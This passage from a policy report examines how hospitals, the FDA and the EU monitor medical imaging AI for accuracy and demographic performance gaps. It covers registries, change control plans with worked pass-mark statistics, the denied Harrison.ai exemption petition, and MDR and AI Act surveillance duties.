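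Pooling data from ten hospitals cuts the wait to about two months, which is the best argument for a registry. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same software version and threshold. Analysts should also compare patients within each hospital before combining the results, because otherwise a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between groups, as it did in Lotfinia and colleagues' pooled data. If one hospital's scanner causes the problem, pooling makes it harder to detect because data from the nine unaffected hospitals dilute the effect.

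Errors in the labels increase the time needed to detect a gap. Suppose a language model finds every true case in the reports but also records the disease in 1% of patients without it, and the imaging software has a specificity of 95%. A third of the recorded cases are then false, the measured gap shrinks from ten points to less than seven, and the time needed at one hospital grows from 19 months to about seven and a half years.

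The hospital could correct most of these errors by having someone read the reports for scans that were recorded as positive but that the software marked negative. In this example, there would be about 210 such reports a year, which would take a few days to read. This would not find cases that the radiologist missed, for which the hospital needs later diagnoses.

### Who has to measure, and who pays

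No general US rule requires hospitals to measure the accuracy of the imaging AI they use. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* cites regulatory requirements for manufacturers but only standards and voluntary frameworks for hospitals. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just imaging.

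The FDA is still working out how to do this measurement. In September 2025 it asked the public which performance measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer look, and what the barriers are. It also asked about incentives, as Yoo and Bailey note in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

Almost a year later, on 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the non-profit safety organisation ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants. When a registry alerts a hospital to a problem, someone there has to act on it, and Schabacker also urged hospitals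 to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a product off.

British hospitals have somewhat clearer instructions. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a draft from 2025, explains that surveillance is a legal duty for manufacturers. Since October 2024, providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include each program's current version and when they installed it. Without these records, nobody could tell whether error rates changed after an update.

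The rest of the draft advises each department to put one person in charge, compare results with pathology or patient outcomes where possible, and check performance across demographic groups and scanners. For pneumothorax, it suggests first running the software where clinicians cannot see its results, then repeating the audit once they can. In the first stage, the software cannot influence radiologists' reports, which addresses the problem Luis and colleagues could not resolve.

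The college also describes a child with a brain bleed who waited hours for an urgent report. The hospital's triage software was approved only for adults and did not assess the scan, but the radiographer had assumed it would. An audit limited to the scans the software had processed would have left the child out.

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved similar professional guidance in 2026. It advises departments to test products locally before use, monitor them for drift and define when to stop using them. Hospitals that join Assess-AI pay the ACR between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 to register for the first time.

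These fees are modest, but staff time is likely to cost more. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. Shared registries and automated reading of reports partly address this shortage. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used automated reading to label 332,809 scans from 37 US practices, far more than people could label by hand. Investigating an alarm still takes a radiologist and someone who understands the data, and small hospitals may not be able to spare either.

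Policymakers could shift some of the cost of monitoring to vendors. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends that they consider requiring vendors to provide it. That seems fair, since a vendor sells the same product to many hospitals and can more easily combine their results. But the vendor would then control evidence against its own product, so hospitals or an independent registry would need access to the underlying cases.

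An audit can protect privacy because the data it needs do not have to identify anyone. Assess-AI codes the records before they leave the hospital. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested protects privacy further by sending out only summary figures, but outsiders cannot re-examine the data behind them. At one of the two trusts, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them, so they could not do two of their three analyses for that site.

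Missing demographic records are a harder problem. If the hospital in the example knew the race of only half its patients, it would have 20 usable subgroup cases a year instead of 40, and the 19-month wait would become more than three years. The result could also be wrong, because patients whose race nobody recorded may differ from the rest, for instance if more of them arrive as emergencies. Hospitals can fill some of the gaps by linking scans to their main patient records before coding the data. Koch and colleagues' image tests need no demographic records, but they cannot show whether the software misses more disease in one group than in another.

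## Changing a cleared product: change control plans and the Harrison.ai petition

A hospital that spends 19 months collecting cases learns how accurate its software was during those months. If the maker releases a new version in the meantime, the results may not apply to it. Makers update imaging AI to support new scanners, use more training data and sometimes fix the gaps that hospitals find. Under US rules, the FDA reviews some of these updates before release, and makers release the rest on their own judgement.

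### When an update needs a new 510(k)

By default, section 807.81 of the federal regulations requires a maker to submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that for lesser changes, the maker only has to document the change in its own records.

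The maker classifies each change itself, and the FDA may later disagree. Innolitics' *Nihon Kohden Digital Health warning letter* describes a patient monitor that the FDA cleared in July 2022. Three months later, its maker added an alarm-silencing function in a software update. The FDA sent a warning letter because it disagreed with one answer in the company's assessment of whether the change needed a new 510(k).

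Retraining an imaging model is a difficult case for this rule. It alters the numbers inside the model, so the score for any image may change. An update can raise overall accuracy and still miss patients whom the old version caught. But if every retraining needs a new 510(k), a maker has to prepare another application before it can correct a known weakness, which gives it a reason to delay.

### What a change control plan contains

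A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review such updates before the maker has built them. The maker submits the plan with its application for the product. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can release the planned updates without another 510(k), as long as it follows the plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

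Under section 515C, the updated product must keep its intended use and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require performance standards for the updates and notification if the product does not work as intended. Another company that uses the product as a predicate must compare its own device with the version before any updates under the plan. Without that rule, a version that no reviewer had examined could become the benchmark for later products.

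FDA's current guidance on writing a change control plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Like the December 2024 version, it is not binding and divides a plan into three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

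Suppose a company sells software that finds pneumothorax on X-rays from two brands of machine, A and B. The company expects hospitals to buy machines from a third brand, C, whose images look slightly different. The table shows what the company's change control plan might contain.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA looks for | Entry for the new X-ray machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether they are automatic and the same at every site | Retrain once with images from brand C, then release one new version to all hospitals |
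| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing against pass marks set in advance, and releasing the update | Test on new images from hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate pass marks for brand C and for each patient group |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, including unintended bias, of each change alone and of all changes together | Clinics with brand C see mostly younger patients, so retraining could make the software worse for older ones |

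In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommends that makers consider race, ethnicity, sex, age and disease severity when planning updates. It also asks whether the data adequately represent subgroups, including people who belong to more than one. It sets no general pass mark for any of these groups, so the maker proposes pass marks and FDA reviewers accept them or ask for others.

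### Testing an update group by group

The company in the example needs two kinds of pass mark. The FDA has never reviewed the software's accuracy for brand C, so the company sets a minimum of 85%, and the entire 95% interval for sensitivity must lie above it. The new version detects 276 of 300 pneumothorax cases, a sensitivity of 92% with an interval from 88% to 95%, so it passes.

Retraining could also have damaged performance on brands A and B. To check, the company runs the old and new versions on the same X-rays from those machines. Only patients on whom the two versions disagree affect the comparison. If the new version catches g patients whom the old one missed, and misses m whom the old one caught, then among n patients with the disease:

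Change in sensitivity = (g − m) / n

95% interval = change ± 1.96 × √(g + m − (g − m)² / n) / n

The company decides in advance that the lower end of this interval must be above −5 percentage points in every group.

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Newly caught | Newly missed | Change in sensitivity, in points (95% interval) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 | 15 | 11 | +1.0 (−1.5 to +3.5) | Pass |
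| 200 women | 6 | 6 | 0 (−3.4 to +3.4) | Pass |
| 200 men | 9 | 5 | +2.0 (−1.7 to +5.7) | Pass |
| 200 under 65 | 11 | 1 | +5.0 (+1.7 to +8.3) | Pass |
| 200 aged 65 and over | 4 | 10 | −3.0 (−6.6 to +0.6) | Fail |

The new version is slightly better overall and no worse for either sex, but it may be more than six points worse for older patients. The FDA wants each protocol to state that after a failure like this, the maker will record the result and not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files. If it released the update anyway, the product would generally be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

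The update would have passed if the company had promised only that performance would not get significantly worse for any group, because the interval for older patients includes zero. Groups with fewer patients pass that weaker rule more easily, since a small sample rarely produces a significant result, but they tend to block updates under the stricter rule. If the two versions of the product disagreed as often as they do in this example, a harmless update would fail about two times in three in a group of 50 patients, so a maker who adopts the stricter rule has to collect enough cases from each group.

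The number is manageable. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 6.5% of diseased patients, as they do here, an 80% chance of passing requires:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.065 / 0.05² = 204 diseased patients per group

By the formula in the tuberculosis example, detecting a five-point gap between two groups requires about 560 patients in each. Comparing an update with the previous version requires fewer patients because both versions read the same images, which removes much of the chance variation.

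This test compares each group only with its own past results. If the old version flagged 95% of younger patients with the condition and 85% of older ones, a new version with the same two figures would pass. A plan meant to narrow gaps needs a minimum sensitivity for each group or a limit on the difference between groups. The test can also miss a gradual decline. If four updates each lowered a group's accuracy by two percentage points, each could pass against the version before it, and the group would end up eight points worse off. The FDA therefore wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent previous version.

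### An update made under a plan

IMVARIA, a California company, has published the results of one such update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, but neither change was statistically significant.

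The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to ten percentage points. From 41%, that would mean catching almost a quarter fewer patients. The update passed comfortably, since the interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, but a worse update could also have passed.

The plan also required IMVARIA to check subgroups against the earlier version. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup results as exploratory, intended only to reveal gross inconsistencies. The sample could hardly support more, because it was 85.7% White and included only about 43 other patients. About 12 of them would have had the disease at the overall rate, so one changed result would move sensitivity in that group by about eight points.

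IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data, to test version 1. Reusing them made the comparison more precise. But if a company tests version after version on the same patients, it can choose changes that happen to suit those patients and do not help others. Using new test cases for each update would avoid this but cost more.

### What a plan leaves out

A change control plan cannot change a product's intended use, and the FDA considers few changes to its indications (the conditions and patients it is for) suitable for a plan. Extending an adult pneumothorax detector to cover children or spinal fractures would therefore normally need a new 510(k). *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) counts "slight adaptations in the intended use" among acceptable changes, which is looser than the FDA's wording. The paper also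 notes that the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn.

A change control plan could help with demographic gaps, but only those the maker expects. The maker can plan to retrain its software for a subgroup of the original patients once it has more data on them, and then have a version authorised for that subgroup. If a hospital registry showed that a product missed disease in older women, and the plan did not mention them, a significant correction would probably need a new 510(k).

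The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts differently to each hospital. It suggests that makers limit how much automatic updates can change the software. Local adaptation would make an audit much harder, because hospitals that pool their results need to use the same version.

Outsiders may learn little about how an update performed. The maker keeps the test results in its own records, and the FDA does not intend to re-review updates made under a plan when the maker next applies for clearance. The FDA recommends that labelling summarise current performance after an update, and that the public summary describe the planned changes and the tests they must pass. It does not specifically recommend publishing the results broken down by sex, age or race.

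Most products have no change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, including 15 radiology devices. The default rule applies to every update to the other 140.

### What Harrison.ai asked for

Harrison.ai, which sells AI for chest X-rays and brain CT scans, wanted an exemption that covered new products as well as updates. It petitioned the FDA on 22 October 2025, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review). The petition covered software for detection, diagnosis, combined detection and diagnosis, and triage. According to Federal Register (2025), a company with one clearance for any of the first three types could have sold more products of all three types without a 510(k). It could have done the same for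 triage software only if it already had a triage clearance.

A company with a cleared detector for lung abnormalities could therefore have launched software that scores breast lesions for cancer without FDA review. The company would still have had to meet the special controls, including the tests they require, but it would have judged for itself whether the results were good enough. Companies could still have chosen the ordinary 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

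In return, makers would have accepted new duties, listed in the American College of Radiology's (2026) comments to the FDA. They would have had to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the software's results and make the instructions available on screen. They would also have had to supply only sites that had a training programme for the product and whose users were qualified to read the images without it.

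By law, if the FDA does not answer a petition of this kind within 180 days of receiving it, the requested exemption takes effect automatically. For a petition received on 22 October 2025, the deadline was 20 April 2026.

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the US health department had already proposed ending 510(k) review for many devices, including imaging AI. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that radiology organisations opposed it. Harrison.ai asked for a narrower exemption and offered monitoring and training in exchange.

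### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai made its case again after the decision, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The paper argues that American patients are missing out on software already in use elsewhere. The company's most complete system looks for more than 100 findings on one X-ray, much as a radiologist does, but its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 uses. At that rate, 100 findings would take about 70 clearances. The company also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks.

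The petition's best argument is that one product can have 100 findings while the FDA reviews only a few at a time. That mismatch is real, but it is less clear that it leaves patients worse off. Wide use in other countries does not show that the extra findings improve anyone's health, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Products also still reach the market under the current system. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025.

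Harrison.ai also objects to the evidence the FDA expects. For detection software, makers usually run studies in which many radiologists read many cases with and without the software. These studies are slow and expensive, and the company would prefer tests of the software alone, supported by data from other countries. It adds that makers sometimes remove findings from a product to satisfy reviewers, and that the FDA does not systematically track how often this happens. That would be worth measuring, because dropped findings do not appear in the public record.

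Tests of the software alone would suit an audit by demographic group, since a company can run thousands of stored images through it cheaply, without needing radiologists to read them all. But the tests would not show whether radiologists rely on the software too much or ignore it.

### What radiologists said

According to Carey, most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would admit entirely new products, including ones with novel designs or data sources, not just small changes to existing ones.

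The ACR neither endorsed nor rejected the petition outright. Its members worried that hospitals would have to do the checking that the FDA no longer did, without being paid for it, and that small practices would have to trust the makers. Some insurance billing codes depend on FDA clearance, so getting paid for using exempt products might also have been harder. A company could also seek clearance for something easy just to qualify for the exemption for something difficult.

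The American College of Radiology made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition. Several would have changed the bargain considerably:

- Makers would have to connect their products to an independent national registry that reports performance by patient subgroup, and could sell only to sites that take part.
- The public would get a summary of each product, its monitoring plan and the monitoring results, because exempt products would no longer have 510(k) summaries.
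- An earlier clearance would count only for the same type of software, a similar kind of image and comparable technology. Clearance for a chest X-ray detector would not cover a chest CT detector, and clearance for a narrow model would not normally cover one built on a foundation model.
- The FDA would audit monitoring programmes and create a reporting route separate from MAUDE, which the ACR considers inadequate for radiology AI.

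The ACR runs Assess-AI, so it stood to gain from the first recommendation. The argument for independent measurement is still sound, because a maker that has avoided premarket review by promising to monitor its product should not be the only one who sees the results.

The ACR also agreed with Harrison.ai on one point. It suggested that the FDA might accept tests of the software alone, instead of studies showing that readers improve with it, if exempt products could be used only by qualified radiologists.

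### Why the FDA refused

The FDA rejected the petition in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026. One of its main objections was to the idea that an earlier clearance shows a company can be trusted with its next product. "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient", it wrote, in a passage Carey quotes. Each new use needs its own clinical expertise, representative data and way of establishing who has the disease.

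The FDA supported this by reporting that, over several years, it had put every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* takes the same hold rate as a sign that the FDA expects too much.

According to Carey, the FDA went on to clear these applications, so the companies must have resolved the problems. The holds helped patients if companies responded by adding missing patient groups or correcting a flawed reference standard, but mainly caused delay if companies mostly supplied explanations. In either case, the figure is evidence against the petition's eligibility rule, because companies with an earlier clearance had not learned to avoid the problems.

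The FDA's objection is persuasive for audits by demographic group. A company that tested its chest X-ray software on many older women may have almost none in the data for its next product, so the first clearance doesn't show that the second dataset includes enough of them.

It objected that the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate individual monitoring plans. Each maker would have judged the risk of its own product and chosen a plan to match. This matters because plans can differ greatly in what they can detect. A maker could track how often radiologists agree with its software, record no demographic data and truthfully report that it monitors performance. As the hospital examples showed, such a plan could miss a ten-point gap in sensitivity indefinitely.

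This flaw looks easier to repair than the first. The ACR suggested that makers could place their evidence in confidential files open to the FDA, publish their plans and report to a common registry. But if FDA staff had to approve each plan before sale, the exemption would start to resemble the review it was meant to replace and would save companies less time.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if something went wrong. That claim mattered because, when the agency decides whether to exempt a type of device, it generally considers whether users can detect harmful changes before they cause harm. A physician often cannot tell whether the software is right until a biopsy or a later diagnosis, as in the FDA's mammogram example, and by then the patient may have had the wrong treatment or none.

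This objection holds better for some errors than for others. A radiologist who looks at an X-ray can dismiss many false alarms immediately, and too many alarms soon show up in the recall rate, as they did with Google's mammography system. Missed disease is harder to notice, especially when the radiologist misses it too. A gap between groups is harder still, because someone would have to count the errors by group over hundreds of patients.

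Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the FDA argued both that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the agency could not legally grant it. If the second argument is right, the petition might have failed even with better monitoring.

As an alternative, the FDA pointed companies to change control plans and early discussions with its staff. Harrison.ai is right that the plans do not solve its problem. A plan covers updates to a product within its intended use, while the company mainly wanted to add new findings and launch new products.

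### Monitoring in place of review

A change control plan lets a maker release software that the FDA has not examined, as the petition would have. But under a plan, the FDA has approved the test and the pass mark, and the maker must run the test before any patient depends on the software. The petition would have let the maker choose the test and judge its results, and relied on monitoring to catch mistakes.

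Monitoring can only catch mistakes after they happen. In the hospital example, finding a ten-point gap took 64 diseased patients from the smaller group. The software misses about ten of them at 85% sensitivity, compared with about three at 95%, so the gap causes about six extra misses before anyone can show that it exists, although radiologists may catch some of them. Pooling data from several hospitals shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of patients needed. Testing the software on stored images of the same 64 cases would put nobody at risk.

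Running new software silently, as Kelly and colleagues did in London, would avoid much of this harm and still test the software on current patients. A silent period might reasonably replace some premarket evidence, but the conditions the ACR lists do not include one.

Few public summaries of premarket reviews give results by race or ethnicity. A registry like the one the ACR proposed, with results by patient subgroup, could have produced more evidence about unequal performance than the public now gets from 510(k) clearance.

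The FDA could get that evidence without giving up review. According to the Federal Register, the special controls the agency can set for class II devices include post-market surveillance and patient registries, so it could require makers of cleared products to take part in a registry. In August 2026, it instead raised the idea of accepting post-market evidence in place of some premarket evidence for generative AI devices.

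## The European Union's rules for imaging AI

Makers of most imaging AI in the United States would have to conduct routine surveillance only if the FDA added a special control. The European Union already requires it under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021 and makes every manufacturer collect data on a device throughout its lifetime. The EU's AI Act will add duties that directly address bias and groups of people. But these will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a proposed reform of the MDR could exempt devices from most of them.

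### Certifying a pneumothorax detector

To sell its pneumothorax detector in the EU, the company in the change-control example would first have to work out the product's class. Classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR covers software. If doctors use a program's output to make diagnostic or treatment decisions, its class depends on the harm those decisions could cause.

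| Worst harm the decisions could cause | Class |
| --- | --- |
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

A large pneumothorax can kill, so a literal reading would put the detector in class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, is less strict in its software guidance because it also considers how much the decision depends on the program. For a critical condition, it puts software that makes the diagnosis in class III and software that helps with triage in class IIb. The company's detector only moves suspicious X-rays up a worklist, so it is probably class IIb. The class could go up if the company sold the same algorithm to replace the radiologist's reading.

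The company then hires a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has appointed to assess devices. The notified body audits the company's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and monitors its products. It also reads technical documentation, including test results, but not necessarily for every product. Before it issues a certificate, it must read the documentation for at least one device from each group of similar devices in class IIb, or from each broader category of devices in class IIa.

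A company with four similar chest X-ray products could therefore get a certificate for all four after the notified body had read one file. The notified body samples more files later, during audits it must carry out at least once a year. In the United States, each of the four products would normally need its own 510(k). The EU certificate lasts up to five years, and the company can renew it. It allows the company to put the CE mark on its products, followed by the notified body's number.

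The file must include a clinical evaluation, which uses clinical data to show that the product works as intended. The company may use data from an equivalent device, but the EU test of equivalence is stricter than the American one. Both devices must have similar algorithms and serve the same clinical condition or purpose in a similar population, "including as regards age, anatomy and physiology". Annalise's spinal fracture software had a pneumothorax program as its US predicate, but the company could not have used that program's data under the EU test.

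The company must specify which groups of patients the product is for, but the MDR does not require a separate result for each group. If the company runs a clinical investigation, it must describe how well the participants represent the target population. Tests on stored X-rays, like those that supported the Qure.ai and Annalise clearances, generally do not count as clinical investigations.

### The surveillance duties

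Article 83 requires the company to run a surveillance system that "actively and systematically" gathers data on the product's quality, performance and safety. Article 84 requires it to write a surveillance plan. Under Annex III, the plan must cover sources such as incident reports, complaints, registers, published research and public information about similar devices. It must also include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for deciding whether the product's benefits still outweigh its risks.

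A company could build a good demographic audit on these requirements by choosing sensitivity in each age group as an indicator, measuring it through a hospital registry and setting a threshold of 85%. Annex III would also allow it to choose complaints per thousand scans, counted for all patients together, so the quality of the audit depends largely on what the notified body will accept. The FDA objected to the Harrison.ai petition partly because nobody would have evaluated each maker's monitoring plan. In the EU the notified body can evaluate these plans, although it may read them for only a sample of a company's products.

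The surveillance plan must include clinical follow-up, which Part B of Annex XIV describes as a continuous process of collecting clinical data from the product's use. The company can draw on user feedback, published research, registers or studies of its own. One aim is to find systematic use outside the declared purpose, such as using software intended for adults on children. A company that thinks follow-up does not apply to its product must justify this in the plan.

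A follow-up study can meet these requirements and still be too small to compare groups. If the company follows 500 patients and 50 have a pneumothorax, the results can show that the product still works overall. But the study would have only about 25 cases of each sex, far fewer than the 140 per group needed to detect a ten-point gap reliably.

Under Articles 85 and 86, makers of class I devices write a simple surveillance report and update it when necessary. Makers of devices in higher classes write a periodic safety update report, at least every year for class IIb and at least every two years for class IIa. This report gives the main findings of the clinical follow-up, a conclusion on benefits and risks, the volume of sales, and an estimate of the "size and other characteristics of the population using the device".

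That phrase is the closest the MDR's surveillance rules come to addressing demographics. A company could satisfy it by estimating patients' age and sex, without calculating error rates for any group. The sales figures are still useful because they roughly indicate how widely hospitals use a product, which the FDA's MAUDE database does not show.

### Serious incidents and trends

Under Article 87, the company must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. US manufacturers usually have 30 days. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" led to death or serious harm, or might have done so. This can include a missed finding that delays treatment.

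An event counts as an incident only if it involves a malfunction, a decline in performance, inadequate information from the maker or an undesirable side effect. Software can miss some cases even when it works as described, so the EU has the same difficulty as the United States in deciding which misses to report. Hospitals might not report them either. The MDR requires member states to encourage reports from clinicians and patients, but leaves national law to determine whether hospitals must report.

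Article 88 is closer to a statistical audit. A maker must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The maker specifies the expected frequency, the observation period and the statistical method.

Counting all patients together can hide a large increase in one group. Suppose the company normally receives 200 reports a year of missed findings that caused no serious harm, 20 of them about women over 75. If reports about these women double after an update and the rest stay the same, the total rises by only 10%.

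| | Expected reports | Reports after the update | How often chance alone would produce this many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 200 | 220 | About one year in 12 |
| Women over 75 | 20 | 40 | Less than one year in 10,000 |

The company would find no significant increase overall at the usual 5% level, so it would have nothing to report. The increase among older women is unmistakable, but Article 88 does not require the company to count them separately.

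Trend reporting also does not reveal a gap that existed from the start. If the software has always missed more disease in older women, the expected frequency already includes those misses.

### What outsiders can see

A class IIb product generates a lot of paperwork, but most of it stays between the maker, its notified body and the authorities.

| Document | Who receives it | Is it public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
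| Technical documentation, including the surveillance plan | Notified body; authorities on request | No |
| Periodic safety update report | Notified body; authorities on request | No |
| Reports of serious incidents and trends | National authorities | Generally not |
| Field safety notice, which warns users about a correction or recall | Users and national authorities | Yes |
| Device registration and certificate details | Eudamed, the EU's device database | Yes |
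| Instructions for use | Users | The maker must put relevant safety and performance information on its website, if it has one |

The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. It does not require the manufacturer of a class IIb detector to publish an equivalent of Qure.ai's 510(k) summary, so outsiders may learn less about such a detector in the EU than about a similar product in the United States.

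### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI product is automatically high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess. That includes the pneumothorax detector and nearly all other software that helps doctors diagnose patients. A scanner feature that only makes the machine more convenient to use may not count as high-risk, because the 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component.

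Article 10 requires makers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. If patients over 80 supplied 3% of the detector's training images but made up 20% of the hospital's patients, the company would have to consider whether the gap mattered and what to do about it.

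Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The Act does not explain when that is appropriate. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" without that qualification. A notified body may therefore see results by group that a hospital does not. When the instructions do include these results, the MDR's website rule could make them public.

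These are the clearest duties on subgroup performance in either the US or the EU rules for imaging AI, but the Act does not list the groups, set a minimum number of patients or limit the performance gap between groups. It also does not specify a measure, so a maker could report only positive predictive value, which showed no gap between men and women in the tuberculosis study. Technical standards could settle some of these points, but their late arrival was one reason for delaying the high-risk rules.

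Article 72 of the AI Act requires makers to monitor a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on data and accuracy. Makers of medical devices can include this monitoring in their MDR surveillance plan instead of writing a second one. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the maker of relevant problems. The United States has no comparable general rule for hospitals.

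Article 73 requires makers to report serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are still reported under the MDR. In principle, authorities could therefore learn of discrimination even when no patient is known to have been injured. EU law prohibits racial and sex discrimination in services such as healthcare, but its rules on age discrimination mostly concern employment, so a difference in error rates between age groups would be harder to report as a breach. Someone would also have to compare error rates between groups to find such differences in the first place.

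Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker set in advance and described in its original file do not count as substantial. This exemption resembles the US change control plan, although the Act gives much less detail about test methods and pass marks. The exemption applies only to the AI Act. Under the MDR, the maker must still inform its notified body before it makes substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

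National authorities will supervise compliance with these rules, even for a radiology product built on a general-purpose model. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the EU's AI Office has exclusive powers over many systems built on such models, but not over those related to regulated products like medical devices.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

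A company cannot compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin and health as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, but an X-ray with a diagnosis attached is health data, so even an audit by age involves sensitive information.

The AI Act originally gave makers of high-risk systems a legal ground for using such data to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act, moving this ground to a new Article 4a and extending it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI. Lawmakers reasoned that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system. A hospital can now rely on this ground to test its own imaging software for bias.

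Article 4a permits this testing but doesn't require it. According to Cuatrecasas, the processing must be "strictly necessary", a higher standard than the European Commission had proposed. It is allowed only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must also limit re-use of the data it processes, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

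The deletion rule makes repeated audits harder. Suppose a company finds that its software misses more disease in one ethnic group, retrains it and confirms that the gap has closed. Once the company deletes the ethnicity data, it can keep the summary results, but it can no longer test the next version on the same patients and compare groups. It would need to collect new data, which could take years for a small group. The rule protects patients' privacy, and a trusted registry with its own legal basis might be better suited to keeping long-term records.

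Hospitals in France and Germany do not routinely record ethnicity, so a company there may have the legal right to compare results across ethnic groups but lack the data to do it. Hospitals nearly always record sex and age, so missing data are a much weaker excuse for not comparing results across those groups.

### The delay to August 2028

The amending law, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to fixed dates. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

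| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or education |
| Late January 2028 | An 18-month period ends in which existing notified bodies for devices can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices and some other regulated products |

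For medical devices, this is a one-year delay from the original date of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU explain that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing AI systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates.

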